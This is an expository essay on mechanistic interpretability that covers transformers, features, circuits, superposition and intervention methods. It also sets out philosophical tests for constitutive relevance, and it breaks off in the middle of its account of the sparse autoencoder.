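# Features and circuits as units of explanation for neural networks

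## Neural networks, features, circuits and mechanistic explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does some task well. People choose the task and the procedure but not the individual weights, and reading several billion of them would not explain why a language model answers a question as it does. Interpretability researchers look for such explanations. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it that lead from input to output.

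Researchers in that branch mostly explain networks in two ways. Some list features, which are internal variables that represent something, such as a curve in a photograph or the city a sentence is about. Others trace circuits, the parts of a network's computation that carry out a particular task. Philosophers of science have worked for about thirty years on criteria for explaining something by its mechanism, mostly with cells and brains in mind. Researchers can use these criteria to ask whether features and circuits are rival explanations or two parts of the same one.

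### How a transformer computes

Most current language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a paragraph by repeating this step for each new token.

It starts by turning each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. With h for the vectors at the start of a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

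h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Only the heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a share for the current token and each earlier one, and the shares add up to one. It then takes a small projection of each of those tokens' vectors, averages the projections using the shares, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and which information it moves are separable, because different weight matrices determine them.

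The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers in the middle of the MLP are its neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

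A network's activations are all the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. No single coordinate of the residual stream has a special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. In the middle of an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, so individual neurons there are at least natural candidates for units of explanation.

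With the weights filled in, these equations describe a model completely. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that such a description would still be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for offering "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next token" as the explanation. They want an account of which parts of the arithmetic are responsible for which behaviour. Such an account needs parts that are larger or more meaningful than a single weight.

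### Features and circuits as one programme

The pairing of features with circuits comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, and took their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Their first claim was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network made up of features and the weighted edges between them. The third, which they called universality, was that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They presented these claims as speculative, and noted that the last of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, made in 1839,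 turned out to be badly wrong.

The most detailed example from Olah and colleagues is a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. They give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what makes a neuron fire. Images that a computer optimises to excite the neuron show curves, photographs that excite it contain curves, and so do the artificial test images that excite it. Finally, as a curve is rotated, the neuron stops firing and the neuron for the neighbouring orientation starts.

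The remaining arguments concern connections. The weights into a curve detector from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer are positive where their orientations agree along the path of the curve and negative where they are opposed, so one can read a method for detecting curves from the weights. Curve detectors feed into later neurons for which curves would be useful, such as circle detectors. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original.

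So part of the evidence for the feature was evidence about a circuit. Understanding a circuit also depended on understanding its features, because a weight of 0.3 between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what each neuron detects. Olah and colleagues report that the weights became meaningful once they knew this. In 2020, nobody had to choose between features and circuits, since a circuit was a set of features with their connections.

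Universality had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between coarse and fine texture, in a handful of vision networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Six years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They find decent support for a weak version of universality, that different models arrive at similar algorithms. They find less support for the stronger version, that the models' internal representations also converge, and they note that the similarity measures used to support it have proved fragile.

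### Why single neurons proved poor units

The curve detectors were encouraging, but the same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars might share some subtle property and concluded that they do not; the neuron responds to whiskers and also to shiny bonnets. Such polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot consider individually.

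One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car information across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

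For example, a layer with only two neurons, whose activations are points in a plane, can represent three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active alone at strength 1, the activation's projection is 1 onto that feature's direction and −½ onto each of the others. A ReLU in the next layer turns the negative values into zero, so the network recovers the right feature. When two features are active together at strength 1, their vectors partly cancel and each comes out as ½ instead of 1. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together. The tradeoff between the number of features and interference is much better with thousands of dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

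If this is how networks store things, the sensible unit is a direction, and a neuron is just the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. An activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of a feature and each α is how strongly that feature is present in the input at hand. Researchers estimate an α by projecting h onto the matching φ. Finding the directions is a separate problem, and the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained to express each activation with only a few directions from a large set.

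The word "feature" has caused some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the network and for the corresponding property of the input. The two need separate names, so "feature" here means the internal variable, and its "content" is what it stands for, such as curves, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

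Neither superposition nor the sum above is an established fact about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They also cite many studies in which some content has no single direction. They treat linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

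The case against neurons as units of explanation has also weakened recently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the directions from sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from Tigges and colleagues for a 35-billion-parameter model. These results may be compatible with the finding that a single neuron can have several meanings. A neuron with five meanings is hard to label, but perhaps only one of them comes up in the inputs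 for a narrow task.

### Changing a network from inside

Researchers can easily train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's activations whether a word is plural. The probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene, and three interventions are very common.

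Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. For example, many transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". If that probability drops when the model is run again with the head's output set to zero, the head was contributing to it. This inference is less reliable when information is spread over many components, because removing one then disturbs several functions at once.

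Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model first processes "The capital of France is" and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin", but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information about the country and the model uses it for the answer. Researchers repeat this component by component.

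Steering adds a direction φ to the activations h, or amplifies one already there, so that h becomes h + cφ for a chosen strength c. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a unit for the concept "blue", where increasing the unit's activation should shift the output towards blue things and decreasing it should do the opposite. A large c can produce activations that no ordinary text would, so a steering effect is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the success of steering with this direction doesn't show that it is the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal.

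### What a mechanism is

The philosophers known as new mechanists studied how biologists explain things and found few universal laws in those explanations. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions. Entities are the things and activities are what they do, and the definition requires both.

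Machamer and colleagues give the example of how a nerve cell loses its resting charge. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The membrane contains channels, which are proteins with positively charged, corkscrew-shaped sections. When positive charge spreads along the cell, it repels these sections, which rotate and open a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein move into the pore, and their charges make the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, raising the voltage to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts. Each stage brings about the next. Machamer and colleagues hold that the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify the activity that leads from one stage to another.

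The opening of the channel is part of this mechanism, which is itself part of the mechanism by which nerve cells signal to each other. Mechanisms nest, and researchers in each field stop at the parts they don't need to explain further for their purposes. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to quantum physics.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), later definitions drop the requirement of regularity but still hold that every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, stated as what the system does under given conditions, and it determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Philosophers call the relation between these parts and the phenomenon constitutive relevance, and have proposed more than one test for it. Later definitions also keep organisation, which distinguishes a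 mechanism from an aggregate, whose properties are sums of the properties of its parts. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of what heads and MLPs have written into it, but it isn't an aggregate in this sense, because each contribution depends on what earlier layers have already added, so removing one changes those that follow.

### Discovering mechanisms in a network

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this philosophy to deep learning, using steps that philosophers had identified by studying how biologists work. Decomposition breaks a system into parts, or its behaviour into subtasks. Localisation matches each subtask to a part that performs it. Recomposition, which is optional, builds a working model from the parts to test whether it behaves like the original.

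Researchers have done all of these with the curve detectors. In a follow-up to *Zoom In*, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families and traced the weights between them back to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed rudimentary lines, which feed lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. They then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to reproduce the families and their connections, and gave it the same artificial images. Its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Recomposition is a harder test than labelling neurons because an account that left out an important part would probably fail it.

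Rabiza's other case is a small language model. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and activating a feature had predictable effects on the output. Rabiza describes no recomposition in this case, and the researchers ended up with a long list of labelled parts.

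Some philosophers would object that a neural network is not a mechanism, because it specifies a computation abstractly and leaves out the physical parts that carry it out. Rabiza answers that the specification still constrains any hardware that runs it, and so counts as a mechanism sketch, an account that deliberately omits some structural details. Machamer and colleagues already allowed that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once someone writes it as a program and runs it on a machine. This seems enough here, since whether a feature or an attention head explains a model's answer is not a question about voltages in the chip.

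### One explanation or two

Since 2020, research on the two parts of the *Zoom In* programme, features and circuits, has partly separated. Much work with sparse autoencoders produces features but no circuits. Barez and colleagues describe a line of circuit research that looks for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces a behaviour over a whole set of prompts. These circuits need not include features. Another line of research connects features into a graph for a single prompt, which is closer to the original idea.

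Williams and colleagues regard explaining a network by its features as a representational explanation, one that accounts for behaviour by internal components whose function is to carry information about something else. A mechanistic explanation, in the sense of Machamer and colleagues, accounts for behaviour by parts, what they do and how they are organised. Those parts need not represent anything, and a sodium channel, for example, does not. This leaves open whether a network's behaviour is explained by what it represents, by how its parts interact, or by both.

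## How philosophers test whether a part belongs to a mechanism

Every system contains things that have nothing to do with a given phenomenon. *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (Couch, 2011) uses the example of how the human eye tells colours apart. The pupil lets in light, the light changes the shape of pigment molecules in the retina, and the cells containing them start a nerve signal. Waste products also float through the eye, but they contribute nothing, so an explanation of colour vision should leave them out. The problem of constitutive relevance is how to tell components, the parts that belong to the mechanism, from everything else.

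This is harder when the other things are active at the same time. Performing a mental task increases blood flow in the brain, which MRI researchers routinely measure, but the increase does not help bring about the performance. Carl Craver argued in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that the increase is not a component of the mechanism for the task. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini 2025) quotes his reason, which is that preventing the increase would not prevent the person from performing the task.

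A phenomenon can also depend on something outside its mechanism. In word-stem completion, people see the first letters of a word and supply the rest. Nobody could do this without a beating heart, but Craver treats the heartbeat as a background condition, not a component. A test that only removes things to see whether the phenomenon stops would therefore count some background conditions as components.

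### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test combines two kinds of experiment. He writes S for the system, Ψ-ing for what it does (the phenomenon), X for a part, and Φ-ing for what the part does. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when tapped on the head. Here S is the worm, Ψ-ing is backing up when tapped, X is a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML, and Φ-ing is the neuron's firing.

According to mutual manipulability, X's Φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's Ψ-ing if:

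1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's Φ-ing changes S's Ψ-ing (bottom-up manipulation);
3. some change to S's Ψ-ing changes X's Φ-ing (top-down manipulation).

In a bottom-up experiment, neuroscientists inhibit or stimulate a part and watch the whole animal. In a top-down experiment, they get the animal to do something and record from the part. The heartbeat fails the top-down test for word completion, since getting someone to complete words does not change whether the heart beats. Craver also counts a part as irrelevant if changing the part does not affect the behavior of the whole and changing that behavior does not affect the part.

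Under this wording, the test leaves blood flow undecided. Giving someone a task changes the blood flow, so top-down manipulation works and only bottom-up manipulation fails, but the condition for irrelevance requires both to fail. Craver nevertheless excludes blood flow just because bottom-up manipulation fails. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that he must have intended the test to exclude parts as well as include them, because he repeatedly uses it that way. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the test was only ever a sufficient condition, and that parts which pass one half and fail the other remain undecided. If so, the test gives no grounds for excluding blood flow, though excluding it was one of the test's main attractions.

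### The objection from ideal interventions

The manipulations in Craver's test must be ideal interventions, a notion from James Woodward's theory of causation. When researchers change X to see whether Y changes, their intervention is ideal if it causes the change in X, overrides X's other causes, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with any other cause of Y. Otherwise Y might change for a reason that has nothing to do with X.

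Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no top-down experiment can meet this standard. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Cells in the plant release potassium and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The movement is Ψ, and the potassium release is one of the Φs. The argument goes like this:

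1. Suppose that the potassium release is a component. Then, by Craver's test, there is an ideal intervention on the movement that also changes the potassium release.
2. The movement depends on what the parts do, in the sense that it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. (Philosophers say that it supervenes on them.) So whatever causes a change in the movement also causes a change in some part.
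3. There are three ways for an intervention to cause both changes. It could change the movement, which then changes the part. It could change the part, which then changes the movement. Or it could cause the two changes along separate paths.
4. The first two require a whole and its own part to be cause and effect. Most philosophers of mechanism reject this, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a whole contains its parts.
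5. So the intervention reaches the part along a separate path. But an ideal intervention on the movement may reach the part only by way of the movement, so this one is not ideal.

Touching the leaf is therefore a common cause of the movement and of what happens in the cells. An intervention that did not affect the potassium would avoid this problem, but it would provide no evidence that the potassium release was a component. The same argument applies to every mechanism, so if a part must pass the test to be a component, no mechanism has components. Bottom-up experiments are not affected, because the whole depends on its parts but a part can change without the whole changing.

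One could give up step 4, as Bert Leuridan did in 2012 when he concluded that constitutive relevance is a kind of causation that runs in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter object that this view implies that every mechanism contains causal loops in which wholes and parts act on each other instantaneously.

Woodward later relaxed the definition to let an intervention on X also affect Y through whatever X supervenes on. Touching the leaf then counts as an intervention on the movement. But under the relaxed definition, mutual manipulability is also enough for causation, so the movement and the potassium release again count as causes of each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter block this by requiring that a cause can change before its effect does. A whole and its parts change together, so they never meet this requirement.

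This makes the test consistent, but a correlation between the movement and the potassium is now weak evidence, because the touch causes both. Two effects of one cause are correlated whether or not one is part of the mechanism for the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also require that every intervention on the phenomenon change at least one of the proposed components, a condition they call fat-handedness. If researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaves move, and each also changes something in the cells, a common cause is no longer a good explanation. If the two only shared a cause, researchers would expect to find, sooner or later, a way to make the leaves move without changing the cells. No such way exists if the cells' activities constitute the movement.

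### Dividing the phenomenon in time

Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, thinks fat-handedness is the wrong way to repair the account. Stopping a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer also breaks the windscreen, so one intervention on the driving changes a part of the car that isn't a component of the driving mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter require only that each intervention change some component or other, so a real component might also change under just one intervention. Krickel sees nothing in their requirement that distinguishes such a component from the windscreen. She also points out that nobody can finish checking every intervention.

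Krickel's own solution is to stop treating the phenomenon as a single event. A mouse that swims through a water maze, looking for a platform hidden under the surface, does one thing after another. An earlier stretch of its swimming and a later activity in its hippocampus (a brain region involved in spatial memory) do not overlap, so one can cause the other in the ordinary way. On this account, X's Φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's Ψ-ing if and only if:

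1. X's Φ-ing is a spatial part of S's Ψ-ing and happens during it;
2. some temporal part of S's Ψ-ing causes X's Φ-ing;
3. some temporal part of S's Ψ-ing is an effect of X's Φ-ing.

The activity in the mouse's hippocampus is a component if putting the mouse into the pool at a different spot would have changed that activity, and changing the activity would have changed when the mouse found the platform. The activity of its stomach presumably meets neither condition. The causation is between different stretches of time, so no whole acts on its own part.

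This answers the objection, and researchers need only a few successful interventions instead of an endless series. Background conditions may be more of a problem than Krickel allows. Swimming makes a mouse's heart beat faster, and the faster heartbeat helps the mouse keep swimming, so the heartbeat seems to satisfy all three conditions. Krickel similarly accepts that if a mouse has a weak stomach that growls whenever it moves quickly, and the growling then disturbs its movements, the growling is a component in that mouse. Her definition applies to particular episodes, and she expects researchers to reach general claims by comparing many similar animals.

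### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues also bring time into the test, but describe the phenomenon by its input and output. The input, Ψin, is the condition that starts the phenomenon, such as the tap on the worm's head, and the output, Ψout, is the condition that ends it, such as the backward movement. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm and records from a neuron on the path from the tap to the movement. The tap is then an ordinary cause of what happens next, rather than an action on a whole that changes its part. Harinen (2014) had already proposed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* that an important subset of the relations between parts and phenomena is causal in this way.

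Their criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions that together suffice to show that X's Φ-ing is constitutively relevant:

1. Inhibition: when researchers bring about Ψin while preventing or inhibiting X's Φ-ing, Ψout changes or fails to occur.
2. Stimulation: when researchers stimulate X's Φ-ing, Ψout occurs.
3. Activation: when researchers bring about Ψin and Ψout occurs, they also detect X's Φ-ing.
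4. Matching: the activity that researchers inhibit or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity they detect in the third experiment, and in an overlapping range of values.

Mutual manipulability had no equivalent of the matching condition. Suppose a tap makes a worm's neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher separately makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. Both experiments "activate" the neuron, but they produce different activities, so the second does not show that the bursts do anything. The amount of activity can also fail to match. Brushing the worm's head with a hair raises the neuron's firing rate, and an extreme firing rate can kill the neuron, but no amount of brushing will kill it. Strong steering of a neural network raises the same worry.

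These experiments provide evidence of constitutive relevance but don't define it. Craver and colleagues argue that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, meaning that the input helps to produce the component, which in turn helps to produce the output. This explains why the experiments work, since activation shows that the input drives the part, stimulation shows that the part drives the output, and inhibition shows that the input's usual effect depends on the part.

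Some components fail the test. A person has two kidneys, and each can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other keeps the concentration the same, so the inhibition condition fails even though the removed kidney had been doing half the work. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without the bracket, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket, because it doesn't do anything. Craver and colleagues regard both the kidney and the bracket as components, and conclude that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

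### What the new criterion cannot exclude

Because the criterion is only sufficient, a part that fails one or all of its four conditions may still be a component that these experiments cannot detect. Baumgartner and Casini object that this gives up the main purpose of Craver's original theory, which was to distinguish good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. Some philosophers want to use the criterion to decide whether objects outside the body, such as a wearable display, can be part of a person's thinking. Baumgartner and Casini point out that it could never show that an object is not part of it, so it favours those who think such objects can be.

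Preventing the increase in blood flow does not change task performance, just as removing one kidney does not change the plasma. From these results alone, a researcher cannot tell whether a part is a side effect or a component with a backup. Removing both kidneys would settle the question, but only because physiologists know what the backup is. A researcher who does not know whether a backup exists, or where it is, has to keep looking for one.

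Baumgartner and Casini also doubt that the four conditions are sufficient. Whether they are depends on what "causally between" means. It could mean only that a chain of causal links runs from the input through the part to the output. In that case, the activation experiment and either of the other two would establish the chain, and the matching condition would be unnecessary.

Craver and colleagues also seem to want a continuous process that runs through the part. There can be causal links into and out of a part without such a process. For example, finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold affects hair growth. If the drug cannot push testosterone below that threshold, it still affects testosterone, and testosterone can still affect hair, but the drug never affects hair by this route. The matching condition is presumably there to deal with such cases.

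Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which it fails to do so. An input is connected to an output by two paths, one through the part Φ and one through another part, Ω. Each part is either on or off, and Ω is on whenever the input is on. Everything else depends on which of three background conditions holds:

| Background | What determines whether Φ is on | What it takes for the output to be on |
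|---|---|---|
| 1 | The background, which keeps Φ on | Both Φ and Ω on |
| 2 | Something other than the input | Φ on |
| 3 | The input | Ω on |

Suppose that the inhibition experiment happens to take place in background 1. The researchers turn on the input, and Ω comes on. Φ is already on, so the output comes on too. When they force Φ off, the output goes off. They do the stimulation experiment in background 2, where turning Φ on turns on the output. In the activation experiment, in background 3, they turn on the input and detect both Φ and the output. Φ has only two values, so the values match, and all four conditions hold.

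However, the criterion identifies Φ as a component even though the input never influences the output through it. In backgrounds 1 and 2, Φ does not respond to the input. In background 3, Φ responds, but the output depends only on Ω.

This example works because the background changes between experiments. Craver and colleagues do not forbid that, and requiring the same background throughout would seem to block it. Baumgartner and Casini recommend an existing test with this requirement. Researchers keep the background stable, hold Ω at the value it would have had without their intervention, change the input and check whether the output changes. In this example, the output does not change in any of the three backgrounds. If they hold Φ off instead, changing the input still changes the output in background 3, so Ω is a component and Φ is not. However, researchers must already know what the other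 paths are to use this test.

The bicycle bracket raises a different problem, because pedalling does not affect it and so it is not causally between pedalling and moving on either reading. Craver and colleagues could widen the definition to include standing conditions that make the process possible, but then gravity, oxygen and a moderate temperature would become components of almost everything. They could limit standing conditions to parts of the bicycle, but Baumgartner and Casini think they would then have to bring back the system S, which they had dropped from their description of the phenomenon.

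### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that they first published in 2017, in which the old objection to mutual manipulability becomes the definition. No one can change a phenomenon without also changing some of its components by another path. They propose that this impossibility is what constitution consists in. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon Ψ if and only if it belongs to some set of activities that meets four conditions, given some choice of variables to study:

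1. Parthood: whenever the activities in the set occur, they are a part, in space and time, of an occurrence of the phenomenon.
2. Coupling: every cause of Ψ among the variables is a common cause of Ψ and at least one activity in the set.
3. Minimality: no activity can be dropped from the set without breaking the coupling.
4. No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further variables researchers add.

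The minimality condition seems to answer Krickel's hammer example. A blow that stops the car also changes what the wheels and the engine are doing. A set containing these activities therefore stays coupled to the driving with or without the windscreen, so the condition excludes the windscreen. The theory includes both kidneys, because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. It excludes the bicycle bracket, because pedalling harder changes the movement but not the bracket.

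Unlike matched interlevel experiments, No De-Coupling gives a condition for being a component that is necessary as well as sufficient, so it also defines what is not a component. Researchers can test this condition only by adding more and more causes of the phenomenon and looking for one that affects none of the parts in the set. If they keep failing to find one, they may infer that the set constitutes the phenomenon, because this would explain the failures. If they find one, that set is ruled out, but any of its members might still belong to a different set that cannot be separated from the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that the conclusion that a part is a component and the conclusion that it is not are both inductive.

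### How the tests fit laboratory practice

Craver presented mutual manipulability as a description of what neuroscientists do. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, checked that description against research on long-term potentiation, one of Craver's own examples. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of the connections between neurons after a burst of high-frequency stimulation. Many neuroscientists have thought that the brain stores memories this way, and they have tested the idea for decades.

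An apparently successful bottom-up manipulation can have another explanation. In 1986, Morris and colleagues gave rats AP5, a drug that blocks a receptor needed for long-term potentiation, and the rats became worse at learning a water maze. In 1995, other researchers found that rats trained earlier in a different room could learn while on the drug, even though it still blocked potentiation. The drug may only have made it harder for untrained rats to move.

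A second group of experiments had a similar history. If learning requires strengthening connections, an animal whose connections are already at full strength should be unable to learn. A 1989 study reported this, but a 1993 study reported that animals with more potentiation learned better. Some mice with altered genes could learn a maze even though researchers could not induce potentiation in them. Results were more stable when researchers deleted the receptor in only one region of the hippocampus, which impaired both potentiation and spatial learning.

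Şerban and Holm found surprisingly few top-down experiments, in which researchers change what an animal learns and measure the potentiation. In those they discuss, exploring a new maze might cause both the learning and the potentiation without one being part of the other, a weakness that Baumgartner and Gebharter predicted.

They conclude that No De-Coupling describes this research better than mutual manipulability does. On Craver's test, one good pair of experiments should have been enough to show that potentiation is part of the mechanism for learning. But researchers kept trying to separate potentiation from learning, and sceptics relied on the cases where someone had succeeded. Researchers accepted causal claims about how potentiation itself works much more readily.

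This supports the theory, but not very strongly. If a rat learns while a drug blocks potentiation, a bottom-up manipulation has failed, so a defender of mutual manipulability also has a reason for doubt. The results conflicted, which would make researchers hesitate whatever they thought about constitution. Şerban and Holm grant that Craver's account can explain the demand for more experiments as a concern for robustness, and they studied only one area of neuroscience. Krickel doubts that scientists infer that one thing constitutes another from repeated failures to separate them.

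### What remains disputed

Philosophers still disagree about whether constitutive relevance is anything more than causation. Craver and colleagues maintain that parts do not cause the wholes they belong to, and that a component is one level below its mechanism. But all their experiments test causes, and they establish a component's position on a causal route. Baumgartner and Casini infer that constitutive explanation has become a kind of causal explanation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the new criterion reduces constitution to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. Şerban argues that the criterion solves the problem of impossible interventions only by giving up what was distinctive about constitution.

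The differences between these accounts may not matter much for planning an experiment, since inhibiting a part, stimulating it and recording from it are useful on all of them. They matter more for interpreting a negative result, because only some of the accounts give a definition that a part could fail to meet.

Couch objected that mutual manipulability is a way to find out whether a part is relevant, not a definition of relevance. His own definition adapts J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. A short circuit that starts a house fire is not sufficient by itself, since the fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. But it is a non-redundant part of a set of conditions that is sufficient, even though other sets, perhaps with a fallen lantern, could also have started a fire. Similarly, Couch defines a component as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, but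 not necessary, for the capacity.

If a structure has parts A, B, C and D, and only the first three are needed for what it does, D is not a component. Couch considers only what happened on a particular occasion, so the kidney that filtered the blood was necessary for that filtering even if the other kidney could have taken over. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing and suggest it might help with redundant mechanisms, but say nobody has yet shown how to combine it with their own account.

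Philosophers also disagree about whether standing conditions are components. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism depends on stable structures, like the bicycle bracket, and that these are components. Under No De-Coupling, a structure that doesn't change when the phenomenon changes is not a component, no matter how badly the system would work without it.

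## What a feature dictionary explains

The philosophers' tests start from a part that someone has already identified, such as a neuron or a kidney. Parts are harder to identify in a network where the same neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The most common solution is a feature dictionary, a large set of directions in activation space that a training procedure finds. Any activation the network produces is roughly a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

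Researchers expect to need so many directions because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they first tried to prevent superposition, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings, and a small example shows why. A model has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two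 tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

So they left the language model as it was and trained a second network to take its activations apart.

### The sparse autoencoder

The second network is a sparse autoencoder. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same approach at about the same time. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

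fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, while b and cᵢ are fixed offsets. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

ĥ = b + f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + f₃φ₃ + …

Each φᵢ is a direction of length 1, and these directions are the entries in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following as small as possible, on average, over a large sample of activations:

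loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of which use many features. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction. That would halve the penalty without using fewer features.

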